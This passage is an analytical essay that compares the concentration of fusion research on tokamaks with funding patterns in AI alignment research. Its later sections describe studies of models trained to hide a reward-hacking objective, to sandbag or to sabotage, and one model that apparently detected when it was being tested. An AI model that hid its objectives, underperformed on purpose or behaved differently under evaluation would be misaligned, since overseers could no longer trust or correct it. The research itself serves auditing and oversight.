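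Construction has gone better recently. Workers installed the sixth of the nine sections that form the plasma chamber almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh, which weighs about 1,400 tons with its lifting gear, on 25 and 26 November 2026. The last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Construction of World's Largest "Artificial Sun" on Track* (2026, in Korean).

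No tokamak has improved on the best triple products of the 1990s while the field waits for ITER. This is the clearest delay in the history of tokamak research, and it happened because the field was relying on only one next machine. In the late 1970s the United States, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had each started a giant tokamak, so no single failure could have stopped the work. Small budgets explain much of the move from several machines to one, including the cancellation of the American Compact Ignition Tokamak. The choice of the tokamak also contributed, because a design that works only at great size is expensive, and budgets allow few attempts.

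How much other research ITER displaced is less certain. The Office of Technology Assessment put the cost of Japan's Large Helical Device at about $1 billion in 1995. Allowing for inflation, Europe's latest increase for ITER would pay for about two such machines, but governments would not necessarily have spent the money on fusion. When the United States withdrew from ITER in 1998, it gave alternative concepts more support, but within a much smaller total budget. The 1997 critics had feared that ITER would end research on other designs, but Germany built Wendelstein 7-X while ITER was under way.

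Hirsch has suggested that ITER survives because its supporters would find a change of course "hugely embarrassing". He offers no evidence of their motives and admits that he is guessing. The supporters also have an ordinary reason to continue, since most of the machine now exists and its central experiment has not yet been run.

Private investors have put €11.5 billion into fusion start-ups, by the European Commission's count. On 2 December 2026 the Commission published a fusion strategy that favours no single technology and includes two test facilities, one for magnetic confinement and one for lasers. John Holdren, a former White House science adviser who began working on fusion in the 1960s, says in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) that the tokamak still has by far the best performance of any magnetic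 design. But he warns that large investments made in the hope of early profits could lock the field into technological dead ends.

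## When a research community should concentrate on one approach

A field can be right to spend most of its money on one approach even if it chose that approach for poor reasons, such as imitation. Philosophers of science and economists have built simple models of how a community should divide its effort and how it can settle on the worse approach.

### How much to bet on the favourite

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all choose that method. But only the models would have worked, and the chemists are still looking. Each of them chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if a few had tried the less promising method.

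Kitcher assumed that a method's chance of success rises quickly with the first few workers and then levels off. For n workers it is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is a ceiling that no amount of effort can exceed and k measures how fast effort pays off. If N workers must choose between two methods that cannot both succeed, the best number to put on the stronger one is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

The group should divide whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Dividing therefore makes sense when there are many workers, when effort produces results quickly, or when the two ceilings are close together.

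The same curve can relate funding to the chance of success. In this invented example, a sponsor has ten units of money to spend on two fusion concepts. With x units, concept A succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − e^(−x/4)) and concept B with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−x/4)). Unlike Kitcher's methods, both concepts can succeed, and their chances are independent.

| Units on A | Units on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
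|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

Moving three units from A to B lowers A's chance of success by less than 5 percentage points, because that chance is already near its ceiling. It gives B a 16 per cent chance of success, although in about 6.5 of those 16 points A would have succeeded anyway. The net gain is about 5 points. The sponsor does not need the exact optimum, since every split from 8–2 to 5–5 comes within 2 points of the best.

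### When the split stops paying

The example assumes that the first unit of money is the most productive, which is not true of large experiments. If nothing under eight units can work, the 7–3 split has no chance of success, while putting everything on A still gives a 0.46 chance. Kitcher considered a less extreme case, in which progress is slow until a method has a critical mass of workers. If one method could absorb the whole workforce before levelling off, everyone should work on the better one.

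With a threshold of this kind, a modest budget cut can change the best policy from funding both concepts to funding one. A sponsor with 16 units can fund both at eight each and has a 0.58 chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 0.49 if it spends all 16 on A. With 15 units it can afford only one, so B can lose all its funding even if its estimated prospects haven't changed. This resembles DOE's position in 1986, when it could not afford to run both MFTF-B and TFTR, but it does not explain why DOE also closed experiments that cost a few million dollars a year.

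Splitting effort between two concepts is also less useful if they are likely to fail for the same reason. Suppose both depend on solving the same problem, such as finding a wall material that survives the neutrons. If each concept's own chance of success is unchanged, this dependence makes them more likely to succeed or fail together, so B is less likely to work when A fails.

| Chance that the shared problem is soluble | 7–3 split | All on A |
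|---|---|---|
| No shared problem | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

At 0.5, the split is worse than backing A alone. If the shared problem is soluble, A succeeds 83 per cent of the time with seven units, and B seldom adds anything. If it is insoluble, neither concept works. Neutron damage and the need to breed tritium are shared problems in fusion, so a stellarator programme would have protected the field only against the tokamak's own faults, such as disruptions.

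A sponsor who cannot afford two full programmes may still be able to afford a test. Suppose B's ceiling of 0.3 represents a 30 per cent chance that the concept can work at all, and a full programme still has an eight-unit threshold. A one-unit experiment that established whether B can work would leave nine units. If B can work, spending those nine units on it would give a 0.89 chance of success. Otherwise the sponsor would spend them on A, with a 0.45 chance. Overall, the sponsor would succeed 58 per cent of the time instead of 46, a larger gain than the original split offered.

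If the test errs equally often in both directions, it is worth its price as long as it is right at least about 73 per cent of the time. But a cheap fusion experiment may not be that accurate. The plasma in a small stellarator in the 1970s would have been too cool to reveal the ripple leak, though TMX-U did expose the tandem mirror's main fault.

### Prizes, laboratories and crowds

No sponsor controls a whole field, so Kitcher asked whether researchers would divide themselves sensibly without one. He imagined a second group of chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance at the prize, so a chemist's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As a method becomes crowded, that chance falls, and some chemists leave for the less promising method.

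In the example above, ten such researchers, each contributing one unit of effort, would settle with eight on A and two on B, if we ignore, as Kitcher does, the chance that both succeed. This split gives the field a 0.50 chance of success, nearly the best available, compared with 0.46 if all ten chose the better concept.

Prize-seeking can fail to spread researchers across methods when the weaker method needs a critical mass, because one researcher who switches to it cannot make it work and so has no reason to switch. Kitcher's remedy was to have laboratory directors who can move their whole staff to another method. American fusion research in 1969 was organised in much this way, with the AEC deferring to its four main laboratories. Livermore kept enough people on mirrors, and Los Alamos on pinches, for those concepts to progress. But when Princeton's leaders changed their minds, nearly all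 the country's large-scale stellarator work stopped at once.

Michael Strevens developed the idea of the prize in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets almost all the credit. Strevens argued that this apparently harsh rule helps society by steering researchers towards an efficient division of effort, particularly where a second success would add little to the first. Fusion only partly fits that condition, since a second kind of reactor would be very valuable if it were cheaper.

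The prize, a power plant, was also decades away, too distant to guide anyone's career. In the meantime, physicists earned credit for hotter and longer-lasting plasmas, which tokamaks could produce sooner. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself examined how the priority rule can fail to put scientists on the right problems. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, traced herding to scientists' reluctance to take risks. In his models, rewarding risky research improved a community's progress slightly but significantly.

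The priority rule, which gives credit to whoever is first, may also weaken the checks a research community needs to choose sensibly between approaches. Felipe Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments, because the second team gets little or no credit. The British measurement of T-3 was such a check, and it earned its team a paper in *Nature*, but only because it settled an open dispute. A team that repeated an undisputed result with the usual equipment could expect much less credit.

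### Did physicists follow one another?

People can follow a crowd for good reasons and still make the wrong choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private piece of evidence that is right more often than not, and can see what earlier people did but not their evidence.

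The first person follows their own evidence. If the second person's evidence supports the same choice, they make it too; otherwise they toss a coin. A third person who sees two adoptions should adopt even if their own evidence is unfavourable, because the first adopter's evidence must have been favourable and the second's probably was. Others therefore can't infer the third person's evidence from that choice. This leaves the fourth person, and everyone after that, in the same position as the third, a pattern called an informational cascade.

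If each piece of evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, the crowd makes the wrong choice about 19 per cent of the time, however many people join it, because most of their evidence is never shared. Eleven people who pooled their evidence and followed the majority of it would be wrong only about 3 per cent of the time.

The rush to tokamaks in the summer of 1969 was a little like herding, since several American laboratories proposed them before the British results were in. But these physicists had the Soviet data and were not guessing from one another's behaviour. The British laser measurement then gave everyone the same strong evidence. If it had shown a cool plasma, the proposals would have been hard to defend.

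Cascades are also fragile, because even a large one rests on the little evidence that started it. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can break a cascade. In their simulations with signals that were 75 per cent accurate, the chance of ending in the right cascade rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the public received an average of one extra signal per thousand people, and to 0.98 with ten.

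The American preference for tokamaks was much sturdier than that. It survived the 1980 results from Germany's W7-A, which removed the main reason for abandoning stellarators. Cascades may explain why some physicists dismissed all stellarators because Model C failed, but not why the field stayed with the tokamak once better evidence appeared.

### How a lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur offered a better explanation of persistence. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) considers technologies that improve as more people adopt them. His earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the model in full. Two groups of buyers, one naturally preferring technology A and the other B, arrive in random order, and each purchase makes the chosen technology better for later buyers. If A gets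 far enough ahead, even buyers who naturally prefer B choose A, and from then on A's lead can only grow.

The difference in sales changes like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin, and the contest ends when it reaches a limit on either side. Suppose A wins the whole market once it is four sales ahead, and B once it is six ahead. A then wins with probability 6/10, and the contest lasts 24 sales on average. An economist who knew every buyer's preferences could calculate those odds but could not say which technology would win, because that depends on the order in which buyers happen to arrive. The winner may be the technology that would have been worse if both had been developed equally. If the technologies became less attractive with use, as when the best dam sites run out, buyers would keep turning to the one that had fallen behind, and both would survive.

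Robin Cowan applied this theory to nuclear fission in a 1990 article. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons, though Cowan considered this design inferior to some alternatives. The United States Navy had chosen it for submarines and paid for its early development. When a market for civilian reactors appeared, light-water designs had a long head start, and by the time their competitors were ready, manufacturers and utilities had already committed to light water. Simulations in Cowan's dissertation, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, suggested that stronger learning effects bring lock-in sooner and raise the chance that an inferior technology wins.

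Tokamaks had several sources of increasing returns. From each machine, physicists gained data for predicting how the next one would perform, experience in running it and better heating systems. Theorists wrote computer programs for tokamak plasmas, and students trained on tokamaks. As the machines grew, a rival concept needed more money and more years to reach the same stage. Arthur wrote in a 1989 article that expectations can add to this effect, and they did once DOE had discouraged researchers from proposing anything else.

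However, the tokamak led in 1969 on merit rather than by chance, because it confined plasma better and a power plant needs good confinement. The Navy, by contrast, had chosen light-water reactors to suit submarines. The tokamak is closer to what Arthur called the most common real case, in which people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time and then find it hard to abandon when conditions change. By the 1980s, theorists knew how to design better stellarators, but American laboratories had already built their programmes around tokamaks.

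Lock-in was weaker in fusion than in Arthur's market for two reasons. Much of what physicists learned on tokamaks was useful for other concepts, so the leader's progress also helped its rivals. Fusion also had no customers, only a few government sponsors, who could choose to pay for an unpopular concept. Arthur considered such a policy but noted that exploring many unknown paths is expensive and the eventual return is uncertain. He also showed that a modest subsidy can change the outcome only before lock-in. By this reasoning, a stellarator group in 1970 would have been a better investment than DOE's small competition for new ideas in the 1990s.

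### Whether to tell everyone at once

A community can also drop a good approach because poor results from it spread too quickly. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods and share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. In some conditions, communities with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better method, but they took longer.

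A medical example shows why. Suppose an established treatment works half the time and a new one works 60 per cent of the time. Ten trials of the new treatment will produce four successes or fewer about one time in six. If everyone hears that result, they may all go back to the old treatment, and then nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. If three groups each run ten trials without sharing results, there is a 42 per cent chance that at least one is misled but less than a 0.5 per cent chance that all three are, so at least one group will almost certainly continue. Pooling all thirty trials before deciding would mislead the whole community about 10 per cent of the time.

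In a 2010 paper, Zollman described how most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large 1954 study found no bacteria in human stomachs. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and were right. Zollman also found that stubborn researchers can keep a community from abandoning an idea as effectively as poor communication can, but that a community with both may take far too long to agree.

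Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings and found that the benefit of isolation mostly disappeared. It remained only when the problem was very hard, with few researchers, small experiments and two methods of nearly equal quality. They concluded that real scientists should not be advised to communicate less.

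The comparison between T-3 and Model C was fairly easy to judge. The reported difference in confinement was far larger than chance was likely to produce, and both results were based on years of experiments. The evidence about stellarators in general was weaker. It came largely from one laboratory, whose machines shared many features, so even a great many discharges amounted to only a few independent tests of the concept.

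News of Princeton's stellarator nearly ended the tokamak in 1958, when it almost led Kurchatov to drop T-3. T-3 survived because a group in Moscow could argue for its own design. West German and Japanese physicists later continued with stellarators, despite knowing all about Princeton's failures, because they had their own laboratories and budgets. In both cases, having a separate group to work on it helped the neglected design more than a lack of news from Princeton did.

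### The case for parallel development

A 2024 paper in *Oxford Open Energy* argued for developing many fusion concepts in parallel. The worked example supports this as long as sponsors can afford a useful experiment on each concept. Most of the smaller American machines of the 1980s and early 1990s were cheap enough that a sponsor could run several on a small part of the fusion budget.

Parallel development is harder to justify once concepts pass their early tests, because each then needs a much larger machine. A sponsor that has funded a dozen small experiments may be unable to build even two large ones, and dividing the money equally could leave every project with too little to build the machine it needs. Parallel development therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for which concepts will go forward and on what evidence. The 1976 planners had at least set dates for assessing each concept,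 but Congress did not provide the money their schedule assumed.

Private investors now back many fusion companies, so no single sponsor has to pay for every concept, and stronger superconducting magnets may make it possible to prove some designs in smaller machines. But the field is less protected against failure than the number of companies suggests. Ten companies that need the same wall material and tritium supply could all fail for the same reason. Work on those shared problems would help whichever concept turned out best, but a company has little incentive to pay for it if competitors can use the results for free.

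## What the fusion case implies for AI alignment research

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, even when those systems become too capable for people to check unaided. They divide the work into agendas, each with its own methods and account of how it would succeed. The largest is iterative alignment, in which developers train a model, examine its answers and train it again. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

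Other agendas rely less on a model's answers. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model. AI control researchers assume a model may be working against its users and look for safeguards that would work even if it is. Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Red-teamers attack a model to find out when it misbehaves. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers and mostly does not deal with today's models.

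### Where the people and the money are

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, and 10 to 50 on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. These are rough guesses, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda and alignment training inside a company is hard to separate from ordinary product development.

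Papers are easier to count than staff. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, mainly to show how little safety research deals with racism. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 72 per cent were on interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training. The table gives the shares for three groups of topics and the approximate numbers of papers calculated from them.

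| | 2020 | Papers | 2025 | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 56% | 19 | 33% | 420 |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 6 | 60% | 770 |
| Agent foundations | 18% | 6 | 1% | 8 |

Agent foundations almost vanished as a share of the field because its number of papers hardly changed while the field grew nearly fortyfold. Newcomers worked on other agendas, and some of the established researchers left too. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 collection of data on the field, MIRI, the institute that founded the agenda, gave up technical research for communications and policy in 2024.

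The same collection has 69 interpretability papers from 2021 and 657 from 2025. Its total for all safety papers rose from 351 to 3,813, so interpretability's share fell from about 20 to 17 per cent. The counts come from different keyword searches and the shares are rough, but they do not seem to show safety research converging on interpretability.

Philanthropic money is more concentrated. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) attributes about $409 million of the $566 million that its listed funders gave in 2025, or 72 per cent, to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The bulletin's forecasts imply a share of about half in 2026. The list counts some money twice, includes policy work, and leaves out government funding and the AI companies' own spending.

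A dominant funder can still back many agendas, and other funders exist. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund with government, company and charitable backers. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a first round of projects in fields from learning theory to economics, chosen from more than 800 applications.

These data are too sparse to show herding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists only $1.04 million in itemised grants for interpretability, which excludes the salaries of the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers also disagree on what to count. Silva's method classed as safety research only 27 per cent of the 1,882 papers that an earlier study had put in that category. Even a perfect count would not show whether researchers had followed one another or reached the same conclusion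 independently.

### The argument from fusion

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighed the case for merging the West's efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, replied that centralising would slow progress, as it had in fusion. In the commenter's account, tokamak advocates worked out how performance grew with size, asked for one very large machine instead of many small ones, and won the contest for government funding for about half a century. The commenter added that far better designs, which would not need such scale, probably exist but went undiscovered because research on alternatives mostly stopped.

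Forethought had counted a possible slowdown against a single AI project, because it might keep the West from extending its lead over China. Forethought understood the commenter to be counting the slowdown in the project's favour, since slower AI progress would leave more time for alignment. For alignment research itself, the fusion argument counts against centralising, because slower progress in alignment is only a loss.

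The account fits the later history of fusion better than its beginning. American laboratories took up the tokamak because of T-3's results, when nobody could predict how a larger one would behave. The push for larger machines came in the 1970s, and even then the government built a large mirror machine alongside TFTR. By 1995, when tokamaks received most of the fusion budget, the account was about right.

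The claim about undiscovered designs is much weaker. Work on alternatives continued abroad, and the most successful of them, the stellarator, also needed a large and costly machine. The other magnetic designs are still far behind. They had little funding, so the gap does not prove they are bad, and no historical record can rule out a design nobody has thought of. But the claim needs to be backed by some reason to believe such a design exists, and no one in the debate gave one.

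Another participant suggested that fusion research centralised because fusion was hard, and that private companies are trying again because magnets, materials and electronics have improved. Someone replied that these advances arrived at different times, and that researchers could have used some of them decades ago. Both have a point, since some later progress on mirrors depended on new superconductors and some needed only new ideas.

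The American government closed cheap experiments before they produced their data, and let researchers know that proposing anything but a tokamak was a waste of time. The narrower warning for alignment research is that a funder with most of the field's grant money could do the same without intending to.

### The rise of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is a better place to test for herding than the field's totals, because many researchers quickly took up one method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and were then disappointed by it. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number seldom stands for one recognisable idea. An SAE rewrites each list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each remaining entry, or feature, stands for one concept.

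If x is the list of activations, a common version calculates

f = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c,

where f is the list of features, x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x from them, and σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f),

where λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. Researchers can easily measure both terms, and can compare SAEs by how well they trade one against the other. But a good score does not show that the features are concepts the model uses, because nobody has a list of the true ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got round this by making artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered 9 per cent of them.

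In an early progress report, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and studying the basic science of SAEs. In 2025 the team asked whether this work had made anything useful possible. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot, which has a purpose beyond interpretability itself. They trained detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test requests included jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data.

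The rival method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights learned from labelled examples. The team expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. Instead, the linear probe did better, scoring 0.999 on the new requests, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it fitted them, but did worse than the linear probe on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

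The team also ran a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Its score on the new requests was 0.04 to 0.05 lower, so the SAE had lost some of the information the task needed.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training examples contained questions. A detector could have relied on question marks instead of harmful content. The team corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAEs' discovery.

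Smith and colleagues would not have changed course on this result alone, but other groups were getting similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods did as well as SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly fooled by good results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. The DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it.

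Researchers had a legitimate reason to try sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because a method that could read a model's concepts would have transformed the field. But the checks on the method were weak. Kantamneni and colleagues noted in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that few negative results had been published and that the positive studies had been uneven in comparing SAEs with other methods. Researchers who see only one another's successes will tend to overrate a method, even if each of them is careful. This suggests herding, but without records of why people chose SAEs, it isn't proof.

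The correction came quickly by the standards of fusion, and none of the researchers had to close a laboratory or scrap a machine. A leading team tested its own favourite method, published the negative results and turned to other work, including comparisons between models and the study of models deliberately trained to deceive. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes the approach that followed, in which researchers apply lightweight tools such as probes to specific safety problems and no longer try to explain a whole model.

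### A planted objective

Alignment research has had a test similar to the Culham team's visit to Moscow. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret objective and asked four teams to discover it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their faults. The researchers first gave the model invented documents describing 52 such faults, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, whatever the dish. They then trained it to exploit the faults and to hide that it was doing so.

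Three of the four teams found the objective, according to United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies, while the successful teams could also study its training data and internal activations. SAEs helped them trace the odd behaviour to the invented documents, although an ordinary search of the training data sometimes worked as well. So SAEs were of some use in an open-ended search, even though they had done worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests.

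Four teams is a small sample, and people who know the answer cannot play again, so Anthropic built AI agents to play the same game repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time, and a system combining the findings of many agents found it 42 per cent of the time. The developers had used this game while building the agents, which may have inflated these rates.

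The Culham physicists measured an unknown temperature with an instrument they already trusted, whereas Anthropic's auditors were looking for an objective that Anthropic had planted. The auditors' task was closer to calibrating an instrument against a lamp of known spectrum. Their success shows that the methods can find one planted objective, but it does not show that a commercial model has no hidden objective of its own, since an objective that arises by accident might be harder to find.

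Researchers also need to repeat calibrations. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the deceptive model from a publicly available one, with somewhat different training. Two questioning techniques that had exposed the original model's secret in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of attempts almost never worked on the rebuilt one. An SAE feature became active when the rebuilt model exploited the faults, but the group ran no auditing game and could not say whether auditors would have noticed the feature.

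Others have adopted the design. At UK AISI, one team built models that deliberately underperform in tests, and another tried to catch them with ten detection methods. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two harmless ones. One researcher, helped by an AI agent, sorted all five correctly within two hours. This test was easier because the sabotaging models had not been trained in concealment.

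### How far the two fields resemble each other

Alignment research lacks an agreed measure like electron temperature. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates three aims that share the name: doing tasks reliably, behaving with social judgement, and not taking power from people. Progress on one may harm another. For example, a model that understands its situation better may make fewer mistakes but may also be better at hiding its abilities during a safety test. Without a common measure, no single result can settle which agenda to pursue, as T-3's did for confinement concepts. This protects the field from rushing to one agenda because of one number, but it also leaves more room for fashion, and an agenda can continue for years without anyone showing that it has failed.

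Most alignment projects are cheap. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, gave $132,000 to eight applicants in its first round, an average of $16,500 each, according to Manifund. In fusion, a concept that passed its early tests needed a machine costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and budgets could not cover two such machines. Alignment research faces few barriers like that. The main exception is research that requires access to the internals of the most advanced models, which only the companies that build them can grant.

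A fusion reactor is either a tokamak or something else, but several alignment methods can be used on the same model, as the successful auditing teams showed. An agenda therefore does not have to replace the others to be worth funding. But methods that depend on a model's behaviour can all fail together if the model can detect that it is being tested. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which translated the model's internal activations into text, found signs of such detection in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts, against under 1 per cent of real use. This is a good reason to keep funding methods that examine a model's internals, even while behavioural methods seem to be working.

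Companies are a stronger force for convergence in alignment than they were in fusion, where there was no product to sell. RLHF makes a chatbot more pleasant to use as well as safer, so companies would pay for it anyway. By the same collection's count, the annual number of papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. A philanthropist's money probably changes little when added to iterative alignment, but it could make up most of the budget of an agenda with no commercial use.

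Time may also be short. Arb Research lists the dates by which company leaders expect AI to do all AI research by itself, including mid-2027, March 2028 and a range from 2028 to 2035. If these are even roughly right, an agenda that needs a quarter of a century, as the advanced stellarator did, is a poor fallback. This is the best argument for concentrating effort. Work on today's models gives quick feedback, developers can use the results at once, and a team large enough to share tools and train newcomers will finish sooner than several small ones.

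That argument is persuasive for allocating people and computing power inside the companies, where access is scarce, but less so for grants. When a project costs tens of thousands of dollars, a funder can try dozens of unusual ideas without slowing the main effort. A short deadline also makes it more important to learn early about any flaw in the main effort.

### Whether AI can do the exploring

AI agents could further reduce the resources that small agendas need by doing work for which no human is available. The auditing agents that Anthropic built in 2025 were better at tasks a person had defined than at open-ended investigation. One agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named, and in 88 per cent of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The agent given the open-ended task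 of finding a model's hidden objective tended to fixate on its first ideas.

A third agent looked for worrying behaviour of any kind and found seven of the ten examples researchers had planted. To do so, it produced many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review.

Running many agents at once helps less than one might expect. If a single attempt at Anthropic's auditing game succeeds 13 per cent of the time, at least one of four independent attempts should succeed 43 per cent of the time. Anthropic's combined system used many agents but reached only 42 per cent, probably because the agents made similar mistakes or the system did not always recognise the right answer. In the sabotage test, the AI agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its own report, and a person had to read transcripts to find the others.

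When AI labour is cheap, the main limit on research becomes the number of people who can tell a good result from a bad one. A neglected agenda may have only three or four such people, while a popular one has many. AI agents will also make the most progress where a computer can check the answer, so they could easily widen the gap between agendas with clear tests and those without. Funders who want AI to explore neglected ideas will also have to pay for expert reviewers.

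### What funders could do

Both histories support outside replication more than any other measure, but it is rare in alignment. An audit of ten papers in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found none that cited an independent replication or a third-party audit of its main claim. The sample is small, but the SAE results show what can happen when strong comparisons come late. Funders could pay a second group to repeat any result that is about to attract a lot of money, and could ask in advance for the model and data, which Sheshadri and colleagues provided for their work. If the result depends on a company's private model, the company would have to give outsiders access, much as Artsimovich did. Replication grants also give researchers a reason to do work that otherwise earns little credit.

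Reserving a share of money for minority agendas would cost very little. The Corrigibility Research Fund turned down more than nine-tenths of its hundred or so applicants. Funding all of them at the same average would have cost about $1.7 million, or 0.3 per cent of what the bulletin's funders gave in 2025. Many of the rejected proposals were no doubt weak, and a reserve that had to be spent every year would pay for some of them. A funder could avoid this by carrying over unspent money and having people outside the dominant agendas choose the grants. The reserve should probably go to agendas that companies have no reason to support and that would not fail for the same reasons as iterative alignment, rather than to any agenda that happens to be unpopular.

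Stopping rules are harder to get right. The DeepMind team came close to having one. It picked a useful task and a fair baseline before it knew the results, but it did not say beforehand what result would make it stop. A funder and a research group could agree on such a rule at the start, as the 1976 fusion planners tried to do. They might decide that a method must beat the best simple alternative on two of three named tasks within two years or lose most of its new funding.

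A rule for dropping methods that fail a test could drop one that is only immature. Smith and colleagues found it very hard to tell SAEs' fixable faults from their fundamental ones, and DOE closed the tandem mirror programme without having established whether the faults in its plugs were fixable. A failed test should therefore cut a large programme down to a small one, leaving a few people to work on the fault. The test should also cover more than one kind of task. A rule based only on how well SAEs detected harmful requests would have ended work on a tool that auditors had found useful.
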